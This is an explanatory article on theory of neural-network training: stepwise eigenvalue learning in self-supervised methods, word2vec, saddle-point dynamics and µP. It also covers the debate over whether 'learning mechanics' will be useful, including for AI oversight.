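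The kernel also comes from the trained network, so the prediction can only be made after training. Simon and colleagues borrowed this approach from work on supervised learning, where the kernel measured after training had predicted the final function of similar networks well. Some of the agreement is probably built in, because if a network ends in a linear layer, its embeddings are weighted sums of the features in the layer before, and the NTK contains the dot products of those same features. The initial kernel gave worse predictions, though still better than chance. The paper gives no figures for it.

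Simon and colleagues expected that much of the remaining gap came from the limited number of views, but they did not report a run with more views. Their shortcut for measuring the kernel may also have introduced error. A network with 50 outputs has a 50-by-50 table of kernel values for each pair of views. The full table required too much computation, so they averaged the outputs and used a single value for each pair, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

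The paper calls the result "fair agreement", which Simon and colleagues changed to "good agreement" in the company's blog post. "Fair" is the better description because the prediction misses between 38% and 48% of the actual subspace.

They also compared the methods with one another. The embeddings from Barlow Twins overlapped by 0.504 with those from each of SimCLR and VICReg, which overlapped with each other by 0.405. These numbers do not depend on the theory and are probably the most direct evidence that the methods learn similar things. However, there is no comparison between two runs of the same method starting from different random weights. The choice of method would matter a lot if such runs overlapped by 0.95, but hardly at all if they overlapped by 0.55.

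For shallow networks, researchers have come closer to predicting the results of training in advance. In their MNIST experiments, Fleissner and colleagues also compared the trained networks' embeddings with those of a kernel model that used the NTK from before training. The wider the network, the closer the two were. Anil and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,000 MNIST images, using a contrastive loss and the added constraint that the output weights stay perpendicular. Principal component analysis on the hidden features of an untrained network gave about the same classification accuracy as training the whole network. Both comparisons cover only the final embeddings, not the order in which networks learn them, and neither involves a network like ResNet-50.

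### Why SSL trains slowly, and three possible remedies

Self-supervised methods usually need many more training steps than supervised ones. Simon and colleagues suggested that this is because the modes with small eigenvalues grow slowly. In their standard runs, a significant fraction of the eigenvalues were still small late in training. They proposed three remedies but did not test them.

The first multiplies the gradient with respect to *F* by (*F*ᵀ*F* + α*I*)⁻¹, where *F* is the matrix of embeddings for a batch, with one row per view. This reduces the gradient along directions where the embeddings already vary a lot, relative to directions where they barely vary. The constant α keeps the result finite. The change could work with any joint-embedding method.

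The second changes the Barlow Twins loss near zero. Replacing each eigenvalue of *C* with its square root turns the loss for one mode from (1 − γ*s*²)² into (1 − √γ|*s*|)². The original loss is flat at *s* = 0, but the new one has a kink there, so even a tiny *s* starts growing at full speed.

The third flattens the loss around its minimum. The obvious way to help slow modes is to raise the learning rate, but this makes the fast modes overshoot. Simon and colleagues gave the example of a loss

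(1 − *s*₁²)² + (1 − 10⁻⁶*s*₂²)².

Any learning rate above 1/4 makes *s*₁ unstable, and at 1/4 a small *s*₂ grows by only about one part in a million per step. A loss such as (1 − γ*s*²)⁴, which has no curvature at its minimum, would allow larger steps.

All three assume that the slow directions are worth learning sooner. According to the theory, the two views share these directions least, so some of them may be close to noise. But the directions learned first are not necessarily the most useful ones. In the blog post, Simon and colleagues noted that the first few modes sometimes represented the hue and saturation of an image's average colour, which would not help much in telling a dog from a horse.

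They cited earlier evidence that embeddings of higher rank do better on later tasks, but higher rank does not always mean higher accuracy. *AdaDim* (2025) reports SimCLR runs on CIFAR-100 and measures their effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings use. At a temperature τ of 0.1, the effective rank was 684 and the accuracy was 49.43%. Raising the temperature to 0.3 lowered the rank to 594 but raised the accuracy to 54.39%. Slightly lowering the learning rate at the first temperature also raised the accuracy, to 54.56%, with the rank almost unchanged at 670.

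### Does removing the steps speed up training?

The closest thing to a test of the slowness argument is in *FroSSL*, by Skean, Dhakal and colleagues (2023). They repeated the eigenvalue measurement with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, training it on STL-10 for five epochs and tracking the 20 largest eigenvalues. In this replication by a separate group, Barlow Twins and VICReg again showed steps.

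Skean and colleagues then asked whether a loss that acts more directly on the eigenvalues would learn faster. Their loss, FroSSL, has two terms. One pulls the views together, and the other is the logarithm of the sum of squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Because they first normalize the embeddings, the eigenvalues have a fixed total, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. For example, the sum of squares is 4 for eigenvalues of 2 and 0, but 2 for eigenvalues of 1 and 1. The sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of squared matrix entries, so the method doesn't need to compute the eigenvalues.

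They also trained each method for 500 epochs and recorded how long it took to reach 80% accuracy. The table compares the four methods for which they reported both measurements, using two views per image.

| Method | Growth of the top 20 eigenvalues | Epochs to 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FroSSL | Fast | 290 |
| VICReg | Slow | 360 |
| Barlow Twins | Slow | 370 |
| CorInfoMax | Fast | 405 |

FroSSL fits the hypothesis, but CorInfoMax, another method that acts on the eigenvalues, contradicts it. Its eigenvalues grew early, yet it was the slowest method tested. Skean and colleagues noted that its largest eigenvalue stayed much further above its 20th than in the other methods, so perhaps the eigenvalues need to become equal as well as grow. The first 20 directions also appeared within a few epochs, whereas reaching 80% took hundreds. The embeddings had 1,024 dimensions, so if slow modes delay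 training, they are mostly modes that Skean and colleagues did not track.

Other changes made a larger difference. Using eight views of each image instead of two reduced FroSSL's time from 290 epochs to 55, although each epoch took longer. With two views, BYOL, the method without visible steps, needed only 187 epochs. This does not clearly support the slowness argument, because the contrastive method MoCo v2 needed 180. Skean and colleagues suspected that BYOL and MoCo v2 both benefit from the stability of a slow-moving second network, which the methods in the table lack.

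VICReg provides some evidence about the second remedy because its loss already contains a square root, which Simon and colleagues conjectured would act somewhat like the one they proposed. But VICReg still showed steps in both groups' experiments and was only ten epochs faster than Barlow Twins.

Nobody appears to have tested the three remedies exactly as Simon and colleagues described them. IsoLoss, which Halvagal and colleagues introduced in 2023, is close to the first, since it uses the eigenvalues to adjust learning rates so that all modes converge at a similar speed. λ-JEPA, a related method from Demirel and colleagues, adds a penalty proportional to −log det(*C*ₕ + ε*I*), where *C*ₕ is the covariance matrix of the main network's output and ε is a small constant. The penalty grows steeply as any eigenvalue approaches zero, so it acts most strongly on the directions with the least variance.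 λ-JEPA beat two recent competitors on ImageNet and on average across eight other image datasets. However, it was designed to prevent collapse, and its better final accuracy doesn't show that it trains faster.

### Predictive methods

Many newer methods hide part of an image and train a network to predict what is missing. Simon and colleagues suspected that the hidden layers of these networks would also gain dimensions in steps if training began from small weights.

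Some of the theory now exists for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the embedding of the missing part instead of its pixels. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analysed a linear JEPA close to collapse. Like BYOL, it has a predictor and a slow-moving second network. Each mode has a driving strength γ (not the γ of the Barlow Twins model) and a decay strength σ, and its growth rate *r* satisfies

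*r*² + (β + σ)*r* + βσ(1 − μ) = 0,

where μ = γ/σ and β is the speed at which the second network follows the first. There is a positive solution, and hence growth, only if μ is above 1. With β and σ both equal to 1, a mode with μ = 2 grows at a rate of 0.41 and one with μ = 1.5 at 0.22, while a mode with μ = 0.5 dies away.

The linear Barlow Twins model has no such threshold for modes with positive eigenvalues, so it can keep learning them until the embedding is full. In a JEPA, the number of modes above the threshold can limit the rank before the embedding is full, and if no modes are above it, the network stays collapsed. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the threshold in more than 800 configurations of a simple JEPA on tabular data. They also designed a predictor that starts close to the identity, which raised effective rank and accuracy on image datasets including ImageNet.

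In De Melo Costa and colleagues' equation, different modes grow exponentially at different rates, which is one of the two conditions for stepwise learning. The other is that each mode stops growing before the next becomes large. Their analysis cannot establish this because it only applies near zero. They were also not looking for steps.

*Context Staircase* (Yao, 2026) reports a different kind of staircase in language models. Their embeddings of tokens, which are word fragments, come to reflect simple statistics of the text before more complex ones. Yao traced this to training from small initial weights.

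## Later theory work and the dispute over its use

Simon's next two papers were about width, the number of neurons in each layer of a network. Engineers had found that wider networks usually perform better, although according to classical statistics, a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its training data. *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023), by Simon, Dhruva Karkada and others, studies random-feature models, which pass the input through a layer of fixed random weights and train only a linear model on top. It shows that with a well-chosen penalty on large weights, the expected error never rises as the model gets wider, so an infinitely wide one does best.

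On Imbue's April 2026 podcast, Simon described this as a proof, for one class of models, of the "discretization hypothesis", the idea that a practical network is a finite approximation to an ideal infinite one, much as a grid of points can approximate a flowing liquid. He also noted that random-feature models leave out the main thing of interest, because their hidden layer doesn't learn.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), by Greg Yang, Simon and Jeremy Bernstein, is about how to keep hidden layers learning as a network gets wider. Suppose a layer turns *n* numbers into *m* numbers, all of typical size 1. The input vector then has a length of about √*n* and the output vector about √*m*, so the weights have to stretch the input by about √(*m*/*n*). The condition is that the weight matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, should scale as √(*m*/*n*), and so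 should the spectral norm of each update to the matrix. If the updates are much smaller than this, the hidden layers of a very wide network barely change, as in the neural tangent kernel limit, and if they are much larger, training becomes unstable.

The condition leads to the same scaling rules as the maximal update parameterization (µP), which Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. Under µP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one.

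### Stepwise learning with words

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, extended the work on stepwise learning from images to text. The paper lists Simon under both Imbue and Berkeley. It concerns word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives each word an embedding of *d* numbers. Training raises the dot product of two embeddings if the words often appear near each other and lowers it if they don't. The resulting embeddings can complete analogies by arithmetic (for example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen"), although the loss does not explicitly reward this.

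Theorists already knew what word2vec would learn if *d* were large enough. The dot product for words *i* and *j* would be log(*P*ᵢⱼ/*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ), where *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the words occur together and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would by chance. In practice *d* is far smaller than the vocabulary, so the embeddings can only approximate this table of logarithms, and it was unclear which approximation training finds. Training does not find the one with the smallest squared error, which uses too much of its capacity on rare pairs because the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together.

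Karkada and colleagues got around this by approximating the loss instead of its solution. They kept only the terms up to fourth order in the weights, gave each word one embedding where word2vec has two, and chose how much each pair of words counts so that the mathematics would simplify. Apart from constants, the loss becomes

‖*WW*ᵀ − *M*‖², with *M*ᵢⱼ = 2(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)/(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

where the rows of *W* are the embeddings. *M*ᵢⱼ is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that do so three times as often, and −2 for words that never do. Rare pairs therefore no longer dominate.

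This loss is quartic in the weights, like the Barlow Twins loss, and training from small weights again picks up one eigenvector at a time. An eigenvector of *M* with eigenvalue λ is half learned at about

τ = log(λ/*s*(0)²)/λ,

where *s*(0) is the initial size of the embeddings along it. Their variance in that direction then levels off at λ. Unlike in the Barlow Twins model, strong directions therefore end up larger and produce bigger drops in the loss.

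To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and compared it with word2vec. The two models learned similar directions, followed a similar course during training, and performed about equally well on standard benchmarks. Each of the top directions matched a recognizable topic.

This result is stronger than the 2023 paper's result for images, where the prediction needed the kernel of an already trained network and was still only roughly right. For the simplified word model, one can compute the final embeddings from word counts and training settings alone. But word2vec has no nonlinear layers, so it is much easier to analyze than a modern language model, which has many and whose representation of a word depends on the rest of the sentence. The solution also relies on the convenient choice of how much each pair counts. For most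 other choices, Karkada and colleagues do not know which approximation training finds.

### Jumps between saddle points

By 2025, theorists had found stepwise learning in many simple models and had mostly analysed each in its own way. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) proposed a single procedure that predicts the steps in several of these models. It covers networks with one hidden layer that start from small weights and train on labels. Simon is one of the paper's eight authors and is again listed under Berkeley and Imbue.

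When all the weights are zero, such a network sits at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still fall. Kunin and colleagues call neurons near zero "dormant" and the others "active". A dormant neuron has almost no effect on the output, so it develops independently of the rest. Its "utility" is the average product of its output and the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet explain. Training then alternates between two phases:

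1. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of higher utility while its weights stay tiny, so the loss is flat. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they can lower the loss no further. This produces the drop, and whatever they leave unexplained is the new residual.

The utility a neuron must accumulate depends on its initial size and on how many weights multiply together in its output. With an initial size of 0.001, the threshold is 6.9 for a product of two weights and 999 for a product of three. Making the initial size a thousand times smaller raises these thresholds to 13.8 and 999,999. Plateaus can therefore be far longer when more weights multiply together.

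Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights approach zero, the procedure matches real training for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they offered a conjecture that fits their experiments. The procedure also reproduces an earlier result about simplified transformers, which learn the data's principal components one at a time when trained to do regression from examples in their input. No one has yet proved that the procedure matches training in general.

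One application is to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of trained networks, had found that networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves and adding them as rotations around a circle. Kunin and colleagues wanted to explain why the waves appear and in what order. They represented each number as a circular shift of a template, a fixed list of *p* values. Any such template is a sum of waves of different frequencies and strengths.

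They proved that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights form waves at the template's strongest frequency, and that it has no other local maxima. Once at least six neurons have learned that frequency, they can remove it from the residual completely, and the remaining neurons then learn the next strongest. This part assumes that all the neurons for one frequency activate together, which simplifies the procedure. In an experiment with *p* = 20 and 18 neurons, the template had three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The predicted drops in loss are the squared strengths divided by *p*, or 5, 1.25 and 0.31.

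The theory explains something that interpretability researchers had discovered without it, and it also predicts the order in which networks learn the frequencies. This prediction is less informative in the setting those researchers usually study, where the template is a single 1 followed by zeros. All frequencies are then equally strong, and the random initial weights presumably decide which come first. Kunin said on the podcast that he planned to study more tasks with known solutions, hoping that the way networks acquire features there will carry over to tasks where nobody knows the right features.

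### The case for learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging and will resemble physics. They call it "learning mechanics". It would describe how training unfolds, use averages over many weights and examples, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. The paper grew out of a week-long retreat in the Berkshires, in Massachusetts, which Simon organized and Imbue funded. It again lists Simon's affiliations as Berkeley and Imbue.

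Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence, and they are fairly open about the gaps in each.

| Line of evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Some simplified models have exact solutions | Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first | A general solvable model that is nonlinear in both data and weights |
| Infinite limits are simpler than finite networks | At infinite width, hidden layers either stay fixed or learn, depending on the scaling | A proof that real networks approximate such limits |
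| Simple empirical laws hold | Loss falls as a power of compute, data and model size | A way to predict the exponents in realistic settings |
| Theorists can separate the effects of different training settings | µP carries learning rates from small models to large ones | A full explanation of why this works so well at practical widths |
| Different networks behave alike | Different image generators turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | An agreed way to measure similarity |

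The 2023 stepwise paper is one of several cited under the first line for the observation that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. On the podcast, Simon said his team had found a candidate for the missing solvable model there and could already work out its training in many cases.

Simon and colleagues cite scaling laws, which help developers divide a computing budget, and µP as practical uses of theory. They also mention new optimizers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Their safety argument is more tentative. They write that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate, and that theory could supply the relevant variables. They add that theory could test assumptions behind interpretability research, such as the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Simon said on the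 podcast that some form of regulation would be necessary, but that he was never quite sure how central a motivation this should be for his work.

### Is the theory useful?

In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, LawrenceC accepts that there may be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. By LawrenceC's account, the field has mostly explained facts that people already knew. The notable exception is hyperparameter scaling methods such as µP, which one can find by experiment or derive from a toy model. Learning mechanics also does not try to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it cannot be used to audit one.

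The first objection is mostly fair to the work described here. Word2vec was 12 years old when Karkada and colleagues solved an approximation to it, and interpretability researchers had already found the waves in modular addition. Explaining known facts is normal in a young science, and Simon and colleagues compare the present stage to the period when physicists had empirical gas laws but no theory of molecules. Correct new predictions would still be better evidence, and the order of the frequencies is a small example.

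The point about toy models is weaker. In the comments, LawrenceC noted that Yang himself could derive much of µP from a multi-layer linear network. But solvable toy models are the paper's first line of evidence, and deep linear networks are its leading example. If a toy model is enough to derive µP, that counts against heavy mathematical machinery, and Simon and colleagues already tell newcomers to value simplicity over technical complexity.

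LawrenceC reported that engineers did not find academic theories of this kind useful for large language models, but Simon said on the podcast that µP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling. Neither gave enough detail to settle this factual disagreement. Some of it may be about what counts as theory, since Simon included the work of the large labs' scaling teams, who measure how the best settings change with model size, often without a derivation.

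The two sides largely agree about auditing. Simon and colleagues write that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They respond to the complaint that theory is far from explaining language models by saying that they expect "local theories" of individual parts to be useful long before anyone can explain a whole model. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it makes the research's contribution to safety indirect, because interpretability researchers would have to find a use for the results.

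Three days later, LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had remembered µP largely as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. After more reading, LawrenceC concluded that Yang had built on earlier work, much of it at Google Brain, on how signals pass through very wide networks, and that this research tradition had made cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. LawrenceC still considered the strong claim, that a theory explains why networks generalize and which features they learn, "far from established", and agreed in the comments that µP by itself has no bearing on safety.

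The credit went to research on infinite width, which Simon contributed to through his work on the spectral condition. This credit did not extend to stepwise learning, which more directly addresses what features networks learn but has no comparable practical success.

### Might AI understand itself first?

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI will work out how neural networks learn before people do. They say that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight will require a theory humans can understand, unless people trust AI systems to police themselves. LawrenceC found this the weakest of their responses, mainly because of the disagreement over how useful current theory is.

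The second of these answers has become less convincing. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI may well soon close several gaps in the theory of stepwise learning that are also well-defined mathematical problems, including whether the linear Barlow Twins model goes through the predicted steps when it starts from small random weights, and whether Kunin and colleagues' procedure matches training in general.

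Other questions in the field are not yet precise. For instance, Simon and colleagues ask how to define a feature and how to measure whether two networks have learned similar representations. A system that is good at proofs may not be good at choosing definitions. But this is only a partial defence, because Imbue's Catalyst has already found the mechanism behind an oddity in the training of small networks, which required experiments and explanation as well as mathematics.

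The answer about oversight is stronger because it doesn't depend on who discovers the theory. People could learn and check a theory that an AI had found, if it was simple enough. However, this is a reason for people to understand the theory, not to discover it first. LawrenceC's point about auditing also counts against this answer. Overseers need to know what a particular system is doing, and they couldn't learn that from a theory of average behaviour during training without much more interpretability work.

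### What Imbue gained

Nobody on the podcast gave an example of the theory improving one of Imbue's own models or agents. The theory would most likely have helped through µP, which Simon presented at the company's journal club when he joined. Imbue was training its own large language models by 2023, so the method was relevant, but Simon did not say whether the company had used it. Imbue's current products are mostly tools built around agents, and a theory of training is less useful for these than for a company whose main business is training models.

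In the clearest link between the theory and a product, the product aids the theory rather than the other way around. Catalyst uses language-model agents to investigate how networks learn. This gives Imbue a demanding test of its software, although Imbue could get such a test without funding theorists.

On the podcast, Albrecht said that all the theory work might make things 10% more efficient "and that's the cap". He said it was also possible that researchers would find they had been building these systems in entirely the wrong way, which could lead to a huge shift. He gave the 10% as an illustration and did not say which outcome he thought more likely.
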